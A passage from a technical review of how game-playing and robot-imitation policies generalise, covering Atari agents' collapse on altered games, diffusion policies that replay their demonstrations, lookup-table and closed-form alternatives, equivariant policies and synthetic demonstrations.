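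IMPALA is another actor-critic method, and its agents used a more complex network than most of the others. Their average score on the altered games stayed above expert human level, the best result of any agent that worked from pixels. However, they lost more than half their score on 10 of the 15 changes that Blüml and colleagues also tested on people.

PPO also collapses, so value learning does not fully explain brittle play, although PPO's critic also learns values and can affect the features it shares with the actor. The failures also have different causes. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and earlier work had found that agents use the paddle to judge the ball's height. Holding the paddle still removes that cue, so this is an unintended rule like the one in CoinRun. A boxer that loses its skill when it changes colour looks more like Witty and colleagues'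 agent, whose responses depended on irrelevant details. The scores alone are not enough to determine which cause applies in Freeway or Kangaroo.

Blüml and colleagues also asked 128 people to play. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the alteration added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different. The comparison favours people somewhat, since they could learn during their 15 minutes on the altered game while the agents' parameters stayed fixed. But people's chance to learn does not explain why the agents did so much worse on the altered games than on the originals.

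Giving the agent a list or map of objects instead of raw pixels helped with some changes. In Boxing, the change of colour barely affected agents that saw only masks of the objects. But when the two boxers swapped starting positions, one such agent's score fell from 94 to −53, while that of the PPO agent with ordinary images fell from 99 to 57. The most robust agents used decision trees over object properties and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Removing irrelevant appearance from the input prevents one kind of local response, but it doesn't ensure that the policy handles new arrangements of the same objects.

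### What still holds for newer agents

The main finding of 2018, that a small, harmless change can ruin a skilled game agent's performance, still holds for newer agents trained on a single game. In the HackAtari tests, an agent using i-DQN, a method published in 2025, scored 666 in unaltered Amidar, 529 when the player became a paint roller, and 70 when the enemies became pigs. *JAXtari* (2026), which introduces a faster and more easily edited set of Atari-style games, describes failure under small changes as a central problem. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses HackAtari to test agents trained on 13 games, so altered games are becoming a regular part of evaluation.

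Random openings may not prepare an agent for every kind of change to a game. The agents that Blüml and colleagues tested had trained with a 25% chance that the game would repeat their previous action, which also pushes an agent into states it would not choose, yet their performance still collapsed in the HackAtari tests. This randomness varies the route through a game but does not change the opponent's behaviour or the player's colour. The HackAtari tests did not systematically vary layer size or training time, so the evidence for Witty and colleagues' findings on those points still comes from one game.

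There is also indirect evidence from agents that train their policy on the predictions of a world model, a learned network that predicts how the game will respond to each action. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) froze the trained world models of several such agents and trained new policies inside them. The new policies scored lower than the originals in 23 of 26 games for the agent DreamerV3 and in all 26 for the agent STORM. When an outside policy played Pong inside the frozen models, the ball or a paddle sometimes vanished. These results come from one training run per agent and test the world models, not the original policies. They suggest that a strong agent's world model may be reliable mainly in the states its own policy visits.

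## A robot diffusion policy that replays its demonstrations

A game agent can visit millions of states by trial and error, but a robot that learns by imitation has only the states its demonstrators recorded, often in 50 to 200 demonstrations. Diffusion policies work well with this little data, even though their networks typically have over 100 million parameters. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, by He, Liu and colleagues, argues that this is because the network memorises the demonstrated action sequences and, for each new image, replays the sequence that went with the most similar training image. He, Liu and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that had learned to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations.

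### From noise to an action sequence

A diffusion policy outputs a short sequence of future actions, such as the next 16 positions of the gripper, as one list of numbers. In training, a program takes a demonstrated sequence a₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

aₜ = αₜa₀ + σₜε.

The noise level t sets the proportions of the mixture aₜ, from almost pure demonstration to almost pure noise. The network receives aₜ, t and the observation o, and predicts the noise ε. Training reduces the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(aₜ, t, o)‖², where ε_θ is the network's prediction.

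To act, the policy starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise in it, the program subtracts part of that estimate, and the two steps repeat, often 100 times, until a clean action sequence remains. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, takes a new observation and starts again from fresh noise.

Different starting noise can lead to different action sequences, which was one of the original arguments for the method. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained by regression may average the two paths and steer the robot into the obstacle, while a diffusion policy can produce one path or the other.

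### Why a perfect fit returns the demonstrations

With a finite set of demonstrations, there is a formula for what a perfectly trained network would compute. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, use it to build policies without training a network at all. Let the noise level s run from 1 (pure noise) to 0, and let the mixture be (1 − s) parts demonstration and s parts noise. For a partly denoised action a, the best estimate of the clean action is

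Σ wᵢaᵢ, with wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖a − (1 − s)aᵢ‖²/2s²),

where the aᵢ are the demonstrated actions and the weights add up to 1. This is a weighted average over stored examples, like the one in VINN, except that the weights depend on distance between actions.

Suppose the demonstrations contain two actions for the same observation, −1 and +1, and the partly denoised action is 0.3. At s = 0.5, the weights are 0.77 for +1 and 0.23 for −1, so the estimate is 0.54. At s = 0.1, the weight on +1 is e⁵⁴ times the weight on −1, so the estimate is almost exactly +1. As the noise shrinks, the weight concentrates on the nearest demonstrated action, so the process ends at −1 or +1 rather than between them.

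In a normal robot dataset, each camera image occurs once and has one recorded action sequence. A network that fits the data perfectly therefore returns that sequence whenever it is given that image again. The training error doesn't determine what the network should do for an image between two training images. It could switch abruptly from one recorded sequence to the other or blend them gradually, and both would fit the demonstrations perfectly. The cup experiment examined which of these happens.

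He and colleagues first illustrated the role of data with a toy problem, in which small diffusion models learned to generate points on the outline of a star.

| Network | 20 training points | 100,000 training points |
|---|---|---|
| About 146 parameters | erratic points | a rough hexagon |
| About 9.5 million parameters | the 20 training points again | the star |

They place diffusion policies, which have a large network and few examples, in the bottom left cell and large image generators in the bottom right. The boundary between the two is gradual. On an ellipse, the large network filled in the curve where training points happened to lie close together and left the wider gaps empty.

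### Thirty cups and a gap

For the robot experiment, a person wearing motion-capture markers demonstrated one grasp at each of 30 cup positions, so no position had two different grasps for the policy to learn. The positions were evenly spaced over the workspace, except for an empty square in the middle. The policy received images from a fixed camera and a camera on the wrist.

There were four kinds of test, and He and colleagues wrote down what a policy that generalised over actions should do in each.

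| Test | Expected if the policy generalises over actions |
|---|---|
| Cup placed between training positions | a path between the neighbouring demonstrations |
| Cup moved slowly across the empty square | intermediate paths, worst in the middle |
| Cup moved out of the fixed camera's view | paths that get steadily worse |
| Distracting objects, changed lighting, or a picture of a cat or dog in place of the fixed camera's view | worse paths as the distraction grows, and erratic ones for the cat and dog |

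Suppose the demonstrations include cups at 10 cm and 20 cm along a line, and the test cup is at 15 cm. A policy that interpolates reaches for 15 cm, while one that replays its demonstrations reaches for 10 cm or 20 cm and may still grasp the cup if the gripper opens wide enough.

### The similarity score

To measure replay, He and colleagues compared each path the policy produced with all the demonstrated paths:

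S = 1 − d(policy, nearest) / d(nearest, second-nearest),

where d is the average distance between matching points on two paths, and "nearest" and "second-nearest" are the demonstrations closest to the policy's path. If those two demonstrations are 10 cm apart throughout, an exact replay of one of them scores 1 − 0/10 = 1. A path halfway between them scores 1 − 5/10 = 0.5.

A low score can mean either interpolation or inaccuracy, because a path that runs 5 cm above the nearest demonstration also scores 0.5, although it doesn't blend demonstrations. The score also depends on how far apart the demonstrations are. An error of 1 cm scores 0.9 when they are 10 cm apart, but 0.5 when they are 2 cm apart. Correct interpolation also scores about 0.9 if the test cup is only 1 cm from a training position, so a high score is most informative when the cup is far from every training position.

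### Replay in all four tests

The policy's paths almost coincided with the demonstrations when cups were at the training positions, and the score was close to 1. When cups were between training positions, each path closely matched one of the four surrounding demonstrations. He et al. report the same pattern when the cup crossed the empty square or left the camera's view. They describe the policy's behaviour in all four tests as near-exact reproduction of a training sequence.

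When distractors were present, the policy tended to fall back on one or two particular demonstrations rather than move erratically. Even the pictures of a cat and a dog produced a path very like one from training. Each replay covers only a short sequence, after which the policy observes again and may continue from a different demonstration. Unlike the droplet's recorded motor commands, it can therefore react to changes, though it never produces a new movement.

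The distractor tests are weaker evidence of replay than they look, because the cup stayed at a training position. A policy that had learned a good general rule and ignored the distractor would also have produced the demonstrated path. The cat and dog results are harder to explain this way, because a rule based on the cup's position in the fixed camera's image would have had no cup to locate. But the wrist camera may still have provided useful information.

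Cups in new positions are the better test, and the replay may be less exact there than the original account suggests. He and colleagues later expanded the work as *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* (2026). A secondary summary of the expanded version reports that the diffusion policy's similarity was 0.94 at training positions but 0.69 as the cup crossed the empty square. At 0.69, the path differs from the nearest demonstration by 31% of the distance to the next one, so it is closer to the nearest demonstration but does not copy it.

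### An explicit lookup policy

If a diffusion policy is a lookup table, an actual lookup table should do the same job. He et al. built one, called ALT (for action lookup table). An encoder turns the two camera images and the gripper's pose into a short list of numbers. They trained the encoder by contrastive learning, which makes the encodings of two altered versions of the same frame (cropped or recoloured, for example) more similar, and those of different frames less similar. ALT stores the encoding of every training frame along with the frame's place in its demonstration. At run time, it finds the stored frame most similar to the current one and plays the actions that followed it. If the similarity of the best match falls below a threshold, ALT flags the situation as unfamiliar, and the robot can do something safe instead.

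They compared ALT with the diffusion policy and with a simpler nearest-neighbour method that compares raw pixels, using an index called a k-d tree.

| Policy | Retrieved the right demonstration | Completed the grasp | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour on pixels | 100% | 63.3% | 0.09 s |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 100% | 2.65 s |
| ALT, without the gripper's pose | 100% | 100% | 0.009 s |

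ALT was about 300 times faster than the diffusion policy and took up 45.5 MB, compared with the policy's 5.3 GB. In seven scenes with distractors or altered images, the diffusion policy's output matched the right demonstration in five, and the pixel method's output did so in six. This version of ALT matched the right demonstration in five scenes and flagged the other two as unfamiliar.

The pixel method always found the right demonstration but failed at more than a third of the grasps. He and colleagues don't explain why. The method may have found the wrong moment within the right demonstration, as the lookup policies that Grachev and colleagues built from a trained π₀ did. Retrieving the right demonstration is not enough to complete the task, so the diffusion policy's perfect retrieval score cannot by itself explain its perfect success rate.

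ALT's success is good evidence that a lookup is enough for this task. But the success rates come from cup placements that He and colleagues count as within the training distribution, which favours a lookup. These placements don't include the empty square. ALT also needed careful tuning of its training time and threshold, and its table grows with every new demonstration, while a diffusion network stays the same size.

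### Recall, quality and mechanism

He and colleagues state that their score measures recall, not quality, so a policy that replays the wrong grasp can still score 1. To find out whether replay helps or hurts, experimenters would have to map where the robot succeeds as the object's position varies.

A network that behaves like a lookup table also doesn't necessarily work like one internally, just as identical actions at system 1's training states could come from a lookup or a rule. A diffusion network could estimate the cup's position and turn it into a path using a formula whose output barely changes around each training position. Its paths would then look like replays, even though it hadn't compared any images.

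*Is Your Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?* (2025) found that diffusion models that take an observation or a text prompt as input consistently deviate from the ideal denoising process, so standard sampling methods that should agree produce different outputs. The formula for the ideal process explains why a perfect fit would memorise, but it only approximately describes a trained policy.

### Policies computed straight from the demonstrations

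Mishra and Manchester's closed-form policies show how far one can get with stored demonstrations and no trained network. With the exact formula, a policy can only return stored actions, so they smooth it in two ways. First, a demonstration's weight also depends on how similar its observation is to the current one:

wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖a − (1 − s)aᵢ‖²/2s² − ‖z − zᵢ‖²/2h²),

where z describes the current observation, zᵢ the stored one, and h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Second, they average the estimate over several slightly perturbed copies of a. Near the midpoint between two demonstrated actions, some copies then favour one and some the other, so the result can be a blend. With very little perturbation, the policy goes back to memorising.

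They tested this policy on simulated tasks where the policy receives object positions instead of images. They compared it with copying the nearest demonstration and with published results for a trained diffusion policy. In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and the score is the percentage of the target covered. The other scores are success rates in percent.

| Task | Copy the nearest | Closed-form policy | Trained diffusion policy (transformer) |
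|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 63 | 80 | 79 |
| Square | 14 | 80 | 89 |
| Transport | 1 | 59 | 84 |
| Can | 2 | 29 | 100 |
| Tool-Hang | 7 | 20 | 87 |

Blending a few similar demonstrations works much better than copying one, and on Push-T and Square it reaches most or all of the trained policy's score. This counts against the strict lookup account, at least on these tasks. On Can and Tool-Hang, the trained network scores far higher than both methods. Mishra and Manchester suspect that Can is hard for their method because the can starts from a much wider range of positions. They think the main bottleneck is judging which observations are similar, which a network may learn to do better than a fixed distance formula. The network's lead could therefore come from better retrieval, a more general rule, or both.

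Mishra and Manchester also found that their policy memorises where observations are sparse, because the nearest demonstration then dominates the weights, and blends demonstrations where there are many similar observations. On Push-T, both their policy and a trained diffusion policy tended to get stuck in a loop when the block was in the top left of the workspace. They suggest using closed-form policies to look for such failures in advance. Preparing one took half a second, while training the network took over four hours.

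### What the noise contributes

Replay would explain how a diffusion policy can work with few demonstrations, but not why the policy should outperform a network trained by regression on the same demonstrations. Pan and colleagues compared regression with flow policies, which are close relatives of diffusion policies, on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. The flow policies had a clear advantage on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that require high precision. The choice of architecture usually mattered more than the choice between regression and flow.

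They also found little sign that the policies produce distinct actions for the same situation. When they repeatedly sampled actions in situations where several should be reasonable, such as a T-shaped block that the robot can approach equally well from either side, the samples formed a single cluster. Averaging 64 samples into one action lowered success on Tool-Hang only from 80% to 76%. The drop should have been larger if the samples had included different approaches, because the average of a left-hand and a right-hand approach should fail. Both Pan and colleagues and He and colleagues attribute such findings to sparse data. When no two demonstrations pass through nearly the same observation, a network can fit them all with one action per observation, and small differences between observations determine the action.

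To find out what does give flow policies their edge, Pan and colleagues stripped the method down to two steps. The first step is ordinary regression from the observation to an action. The second takes a slightly noisy action as an extra input and corrects it. The network trains on the sum of two errors,

‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖²,

where π is the network, a the demonstrated action and z random noise. The last input tells the network which step it is on. When the robot acts, there is no noise, and the second step simply refines the first step's output. This policy roughly matched the flow policies. In LIBERO's most difficult suite of the four they tested, it succeeded in 82.2% of attempts, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. Training with noise but without the second step gave no advantage over regression, and a second step trained without noise did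 worse than regression.

The two-step and flow policies predicted held-out demonstrations no better than regression did, but they differed from it after a disturbance put the state slightly outside the demonstrations. Pan and colleagues measured how much of the policy's action could not be built by combining the expert's actions in neighbouring states. For example, if the neighbouring actions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the action (0.5, 0.5, 0) leaves nothing over, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) leaves 0.2. On Tool-Hang, the flow and two-step policies left less over than regression did. Pan and colleagues suggest that errors in these leftover directions do the most damage in precise tasks, but they cannot yet explain why refinement reduces them.

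This measure does not distinguish replays from blends. An exact copy of a neighbouring action leaves no remainder, and neither does a halfway blend, which would score only 0.5 on He and colleagues' measure. The two sets of results are therefore compatible about what the policies do, but they conflict more directly over whether a lookup is enough. ALT matched a diffusion policy at grasping a cup, while lookup by raw-state distance failed on Tool-Hang in both Pan and colleagues' tests and Mishra and Manchester's. Testing ALT, which uses learned features, on Tool-Hang would help separate the effect of the task from that of the features.

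### Retrieval as data grow

If sparse data cause replay, more data should reduce it. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026), using an artificial task in which replay is easy to detect. Observations and actions each consist of 16 numbers. Only one observation number matters. It determines the location of four intervals, and the first action number must fall in one of them. The other 15 action numbers are random. A policy could get the first action number right by following a rule, but it would practically never come close to a stored action in all 16 numbers unless it was copying that action.

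They defined retrieval as the share of the policy's actions that lie close to a training action. An action counted as close if it was within 5% of the average distance between two random actions by the demonstrator, or within 25% under a looser threshold. They trained diffusion policies on 100 to 100,000 examples, with one action for each observation.

With 1,000 examples, retrieval was high at the training observations, and the policy reproduced only the one action stored for each. With 100,000 examples, retrieval was close to zero, and the policy used all four valid intervals about as often as the demonstrator did. No single observation showed all four options, so the policy must have combined information from many observations. The network and the amount of training were the same in both cases, so this is the clearest evidence that replay depends on the amount of data and is not built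 into diffusion policies.

Retrieval by the 1,000-example policy fell with distance from the nearest training observation, but the policy did not start to use the rule. It still gave practically a single answer for each observation, and for 58% of the new observations tested, almost none of its 1,000 sampled actions were valid. A policy can therefore stop copying without generalising correctly, so a low retrieval score is not evidence of a global rule.

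These numbers are hard to convert into robot demonstrations. A few hundred demonstrations contain tens of thousands of frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and camera images vary in far more than 16 ways. Chew Chia and colleagues think policies trained on typical robot datasets are in or near the range where memorisation occurs.

They also tried to make memorisation less harmful by recording several of the demonstrator's possible actions from the same state. In a simulated truck-unloading task, a policy trained on ten actions per recorded state produced more varied plans than one trained on the same number of examples in the usual format, and searching over its plans was more successful. This only works if the demonstrator can be asked for another action from exactly the same state, which is easy in simulation but hard for a person with a real cup.

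### Longer training and pretraining

Memorisation also grows during training. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, trained two diffusion policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same simulated task and compared their actions on a third set. The policies' actions first became more similar, as if both were learning the same general behaviour, and later became less similar. During training, each policy's actions also moved closer to those in its own training set.

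He and colleagues regard this kind of overfitting as necessary. When they stopped training at the lowest error on held-out data, around step 650, the policy could not reproduce its training actions accurately. But the policy had barely begun to fit its demonstrations by then, so the result shows that stopping that early is bad without showing that memorising is good. In *PAC-DP*, Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained diffusion policies in full, with a penalty for moving the network's weights far from their initial distribution. This reduced error on new data and raised success rates, most of all when there were few demonstrations.

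Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a policy that sticks more closely to its demonstrations may be more reliable near them but less useful elsewhere. Late in training, average success could keep rising while the policy lost the ability to succeed from some difficult starting positions, even with many attempts.

The expanded cup study also compares different kinds of policy trained on the same data. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* reports that ACT, a transformer policy that also outputs action sequences, interpolated between demonstrations but handled unfamiliar images badly. GR00T, a VLA with extensive pretraining, interpolated and handled them well, although He and colleagues' conference slides describe its behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a mixture of interpolation and memorisation. Training on only thirty demonstrations therefore does not make every policy replay them.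 Pretraining can fill some of the gaps between demonstrations, although large pretrained models also contain memorised features of their own.

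## Robot manipulation with objects in new positions

The cup-grasping policy in He et al. mostly followed the path of a nearby demonstration, which works only if the cup is close enough to a training position. Researchers measure how close an object must be by moving it around a table and recording where the robot still succeeds.

### A map of 441 button positions

In *DemoGen*, Xue, Deng and colleagues (2025) made such maps for a simulated arm that presses a button. The button could be anywhere in an area of 30 by 40 cm, which is most of the arm's reach. They used a scripted program to supply demonstrations in four layouts: a single button position, a sparse set of nine, a much larger dense set, and full coverage of the area. For each layout, they trained a 3D Diffusion Policy, which takes a point cloud (a set of 3D points on the visible surfaces) instead of an ordinary image, and tested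 it once at each of 441 positions on a grid. Because the arm could press a large button off-centre and still succeed, they repeated the test with a button a quarter of the size.

The policy succeeded roughly in the areas around the demonstrated positions. With nine demonstrations, it succeeded over much more than nine times the area it did with one. It must therefore have interpolated between demonstrations to some degree, because nine patches of fixed size would cover at most nine times the area of one. It interpolated less well with the small button.

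Extrapolation was weaker. The dense layout had far more demonstrations than the sparse one but covered a similar area. The extra demonstrations near the centre of the table did little to improve performance at positions further out.

### More demonstrations and better encoders

To stop inaccurate motions from counting as successes, Xue and colleagues built a second task in which the arm picks up a peg and inserts it into a socket, with a tolerance of 1 cm. The peg and the socket each had 45 test positions, giving 2,025 combinations, and the number of demonstrations ranged from 25 to 400. Going from 100 to 150 demonstrations improved the 3D policy's performance by 37%, but going from 150 to 200 improved it by only 6%. High precision made the task hard only when the objects' positions also varied widely.

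The 3D policy generalised better than every policy that used 2D images. Image policies with encoders pretrained on large image collections (CLIP and DINOv2) came close, and clearly beat one with an encoder trained from scratch. None of them removed the need for demonstrations across the whole workspace. The training positions came from a slightly larger area than the test positions, so this comparison tests interpolation and doesn't show which encoder extrapolates best.

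Maps from physical robots look similar. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) tested two robot hands on four objects in 72 cells, each a combination of hand, object and position, with ten attempts per cell. Training had started near one central position for each pair of hand and object. The first policy succeeded in 80% of attempts at the 8 central cells, 40% at 21 others, and none at the remaining 43. After two rounds of learning from the robots' own attempts, success at those 21 cells rose to 65%. All 208 successes in the final round came from cells where the first policy had already succeeded at least once, so the extra training made the policy more reliable in those cells but did not extend its success to new ones.

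Success was weakly linked to distance from the training set on Cowling's ball-picking robot, but the two hardest placements were still the two furthest from the smallest training set, at 60 and 38 mm.

### Planning backwards from the button

Most policies predict actions forwards in time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Action*, trained a policy that predicts the last action first. This action is a keyframe, a moment when the gripper opens or closes or the arm almost stops, such as the moment it presses a button. The policy then predicts the action before that, and so on, until it reaches the gripper's present position. For actions a₁ to a_T and an observation o, it models

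p(a₁, …, a_T | o) = p(a_T | o) · p(a_{T−1} | o, a_T) · … · p(a₁ | o, a₂, …, a_T).

Reversing the order of prediction changes where errors accumulate, but not which paths a policy could in principle represent, because the same probabilities can be factored in either order. Suppose each of 20 predicted steps adds an error of 1 mm in the same direction. A path predicted forwards ends 20 mm from the button, whereas one predicted backwards ends at the keyframe and has its accumulated error at the start, where the gripper is in free space and precision matters less.

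Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations of a simulated button-pressing task, then tested the policies on 50 button positions that required interpolation and 50 that required extrapolation.

| Policy | Success, interpolation | Success, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Action | 94% | 48% |
| ACT | 54% | 8% |
| Diffusion policy | 18% | 4% |

Chain-of-Action kept about half its success rate under extrapolation and ACT kept about a seventh, but both lost 46 percentage points. ACT and the diffusion policy also failed often at the interpolation positions, so much of the gap is not due to extrapolation.

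Reversing the path explains only part of the improvement. On ten standard tasks, Chain-of-Action averaged 75.6%, a version that predicted the whole path forwards averaged 66.8%, and ACT averaged 48.8%. About two-thirds of the gain over ACT therefore came with predicting the whole path up to the keyframe, and the rest with reversing it. A version that predicted the keyframe first and then worked forwards scored only 60.0%. These tests did not separate interpolation from extrapolation. Whatever the order, the policy must still work out the keyframe from an image of a button in an unfamiliar place, and an error in the keyframe moves the end of the path.

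### Building a symmetry into the policy

Engineers who know how an action should change when an object moves can build that relation into the network. A policy f is equivariant under a transformation g, such as a rotation, if

f(gx) = g f(x)

for every scene x, so that transforming the scene transforms the action in the same way. Suppose a cup is 10 cm in front of the gripper and the right action is to move 10 cm forwards. If the scene turns 90 degrees to the left, an equivariant policy moves 10 cm to the left, even if no demonstration had a cup there.

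In system 1, the corresponding symmetry is that flipping the sign of the state flips the sign of the action, f(−x) = −f(x). The intended rule u = −x has this symmetry and the unintended rule u = −|x| doesn't, so building it into the policy would rule out the unintended rule without training on negative states. But it would not turn a lookup into a global rule. A lookup with this symmetry would correctly return +3 at x = −3 but would still return −3 at x = 10, because the symmetry relates the responses at x and −x but doesn't determine how the response should grow with distance.

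Robot researchers first used equivariance mainly for simple pick-and-place tasks, according to *EfficientFlow* (2025). Equivariant Diffusion Policy (2024) extended it to closed-loop control with full 3D movement and learned from fewer demonstrations.

An equivariant policy is right only where the task itself is symmetric. In reinforcement learning, this means that rewards and dynamics must stay the same when the state and action change together:

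R(s, a) = R(gs, ga) and P(s′ | s, a) = P(gs′ | gs, ga).

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, give the example of an obstacle that breaks the symmetry of the workspace because it is only on one side. If the policy rotates a motion that is safe on the open side, the arm runs into the obstacle. Limits on how the arm can move also break the symmetry. In one corner near the robot, Xue and colleagues' robot hand could reach plasticine with its wrist vertical but could not grasp a kettle, which needed a horizontal wrist.

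A local break in symmetry can also cause errors elsewhere, because reinforcement learning often estimates a state's value from the values of the states that follow. If the false symmetry adds an error of at most δ to a single update, the final values can be wrong by up to δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that limit is 100δ, though the actual error may be much smaller. Chang and colleagues reduce the problem by training two networks to predict what happens next, only one of which is forced to be symmetric. Where the predictions disagree strongly, the agent switches to an ordinary policy and value estimate. In their experiments, this method beat both strictly and approximately equivariant methods. An imitation policy doesn't learn from its own value estimates, so errors don't spread this way, but it can still steer into the obstacle.

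The camera angle also affects success on new goals. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) tested an equivariant policy on goals outside its training region. In a cube-pushing task, switching to an overhead camera that matched the symmetry raised success from 59% to 80%. When the scene turns, an overhead image turns with it, while a tilted view changes in more complicated ways. In a task where a robot hand moves a ball, a different choice of symmetry cut success from 26% to 6%. Success on familiar goals did not reliably show which choice was better.

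### Synthetic demonstrations

The same geometric relation can go into the training data instead of the network. Xue and colleagues start with one human demonstration and divide it into stretches where the gripper handles an object and stretches where it moves through free space. Let T be the object's original pose (its position and orientation, written as a matrix), T′ its new pose and A the gripper's pose at some moment. The gripper has to keep the same pose relative to the object, so

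T′⁻¹A′ = T⁻¹A, which gives A′ = T′T⁻¹A.

If the object only shifts 20 cm to the right, every gripper position in that stretch shifts 20 cm to the right. A planning program then joins the shifted stretches with new movements through free space. Finally, the method shifts the matching points in the point cloud so that the policy's input fits the new actions. Each synthetic demonstration takes about 0.01 seconds to compute, whereas replaying one on the physical robot takes about two minutes.

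Across eight physical tasks, average success rose from 11.0% when policies were trained on only the human demonstration and two replays of it to 74.6% when they were trained on synthetic demonstrations. Policies trained only on the original movement tended to repeat it wherever the object was. But the global rule here is in the program that generates the data. The network is trained only on examples, which it can fit by responding locally.

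The physical tests cannot show whether the network learned the rule. In seven of the eight tasks, Xue and colleagues generated demonstrations for the same object positions they later tested, plus shifts of up to 1.5 cm around each. They added the shifts because the policies were sensitive to slight errors in placing the objects. That sensitivity suggests a local response.

In *CEI*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) turned one demonstration into 1,000 synthetic button presses, spread over ten 16 cm squares whose centres were 20 cm apart. They tested the robot only at the centres. If the 100 training positions in each square were evenly spaced, the nearest was about 1.3 cm from the centre, so a policy that copied its nearest example could do well. Even so, the robot did worse on the right side of the table, probably because of the camera angle. A test for a global rule would leave part of the table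 out of the synthetic data and put the button there.

Coverage also has limits when the synthetic observations are inaccurate. A single camera sees only one side of an object, so shifting the recorded points shows that same side in every new position, whereas the camera would see a different side if the real object moved. This mismatch grows with distance from the original position. Xue and colleagues found that widening the synthetic coverage eventually stopped helping, and that success on the physical robot fell with distance from the human demonstration, even though synthetic examples covered every test position.

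*MinInter* (2026) reports that movement generation can also fail where the program has to insert long connecting movements, and that shortening them improved the trained policies' success by 4.8% on average. To avoid obstacles, a policy needs training examples that include them. In one of the *DemoGen* tests, a policy trained without obstacles could knock over a coffee cup in its path. After training with synthetic obstacles and planned detours, it avoided real objects in 22 of 25 trials.

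### Predicting from an example and a difference

When nobody knows the right relation in advance, a policy can try to learn it by comparing demonstrations. Pfeifer and colleagues' hybrid does this with nearby examples. Bilinear transduction, the method that Jung and colleagues build on, can use distant ones. For a new situation x, it picks a training example x†, called the anchor, and computes the difference δ = x − x†. It then predicts each number in the action as

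h(δ, x†) = f₁(δ)g₁(x†) + … + f_r(δ)g_r(x†),

where the functions f receive only the difference, the functions g receive only the anchor, and the number of terms r is small.

Suppose the gripper should go to the button's position x. Since x is the sum of an anchor x† and a difference δ, two terms are enough, with f = (1, δ) and g = (x†, 1). If the training buttons lie between 10 and 20 cm, training includes anchors up to 20 cm and differences up to 10 cm. A new button at 30 cm is the 20 cm anchor plus the 10 cm difference, both of which occurred in training, though never together.

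This also shows that the method can be expected to work only where both the anchor and the difference are familiar from training. In system 2, the training states run from 0 to 3, so the largest familiar difference is 3 and the furthest state the method can cover is x = 6. At x = 10, even the closest anchor, 3, leaves an unfamiliar difference of 7.

The small number of terms is what makes a new combination predictable. Imagine a table of correct outputs with one row per difference and one column per anchor. With a single term (r = 1), if the top row is 2 and 4 and the second row starts with 3, the missing entry must be 3 × 4/2 = 6. If the top left entry were close to zero, a small error in it would change the answer enormously. The theorem behind the method reflects this. If the training error is small enough and training covers the required parts,

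test error ≤ κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) × training error,

where κ describes how well training covers the parts, M is the largest possible output, and σ is small when the table is close to the unstable case. Even with κ = 1, M = 1 and σ = 0.5, the factor is 1,025, so the guarantee can be very loose.

Bilinear Flow Policy applies this formula to a flow policy, where it predicts how to move a noisy action towards a clean one. The policy can therefore still produce different valid actions for the same situation. A pretrained encoder turns images into numbers whose differences are useful, and a second network learns which anchors from the same stage of the task give good predictions. Jung and colleagues tested the policy in seven simulated settings and on two physical tasks, with goals outside the training region.

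| Policy | Simulation, exact states | Simulation, images | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow policy | 43% | 30% | 18% |
| Nearest examples plus differences | 36% | 28% | not tested |
| Equivariant policy | 78% | 42% | not tested |
| Bilinear transduction | 86% | 58% | 39% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 96% | 79% | 50% |

On familiar goals in simulation, the ordinary flow policy succeeded 91% to 93% of the time and Bilinear Flow Policy 97% to 98%, so a standard test would have shown little difference between them.

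In one physical task, the robot had to put a mug on a plate outside the region where the plate had been in training. In the other, it had to insert a pipette into 22 holes of a rack after demonstrations on 10 others. The ordinary flow policy often failed even to grasp the mug or pipette, although only the target had moved, a change irrelevant to grasping. In Amidar, a filled line segment similarly disrupted a familiar action.

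The simulated tests stay within the distance that the theory covers. In cube pushing, training targets lay up to 30 cm to one side of the centre line and test targets up to 30 cm to the other, so every test target could be reached by adding a difference seen in training to a training target. The results are good evidence for extrapolation by about the width of the training region. On the physical mug task, the robot failed more often when the plate was further away.

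The method also depends on good anchors and features. Plain bilinear transduction matched anchors by elapsed time, so when the robot fell behind, its difference from the anchor became unfamiliar and the arm often froze. Training the image encoder from scratch cut Bilinear Flow Policy's success on new goals from 76% to 45%. The policy also receives the goal as explicit coordinates, so it doesn't have to find the target in the image.

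Jung and colleagues found two warning signs that could be checked without trial runs on new goals. Bilinear Flow Policy's actions were less accurate for goals whose differences were poorly covered in training. Error on held-out demonstrations also helped predict which of its trained networks would be more accurate on new goals, though not reliably for the ordinary flow policy.

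## Robot models tested on altered benchmark tasks

Most of the robot policies described so far learned one task, so researchers tested them by changing the scene. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also receives a written instruction, so researchers can change the task while keeping the scene the same. In 2025, researchers altered a popular set of simulated tasks in both ways, and models that normally succeeded more than 90% of the time sometimes failed every attempt.

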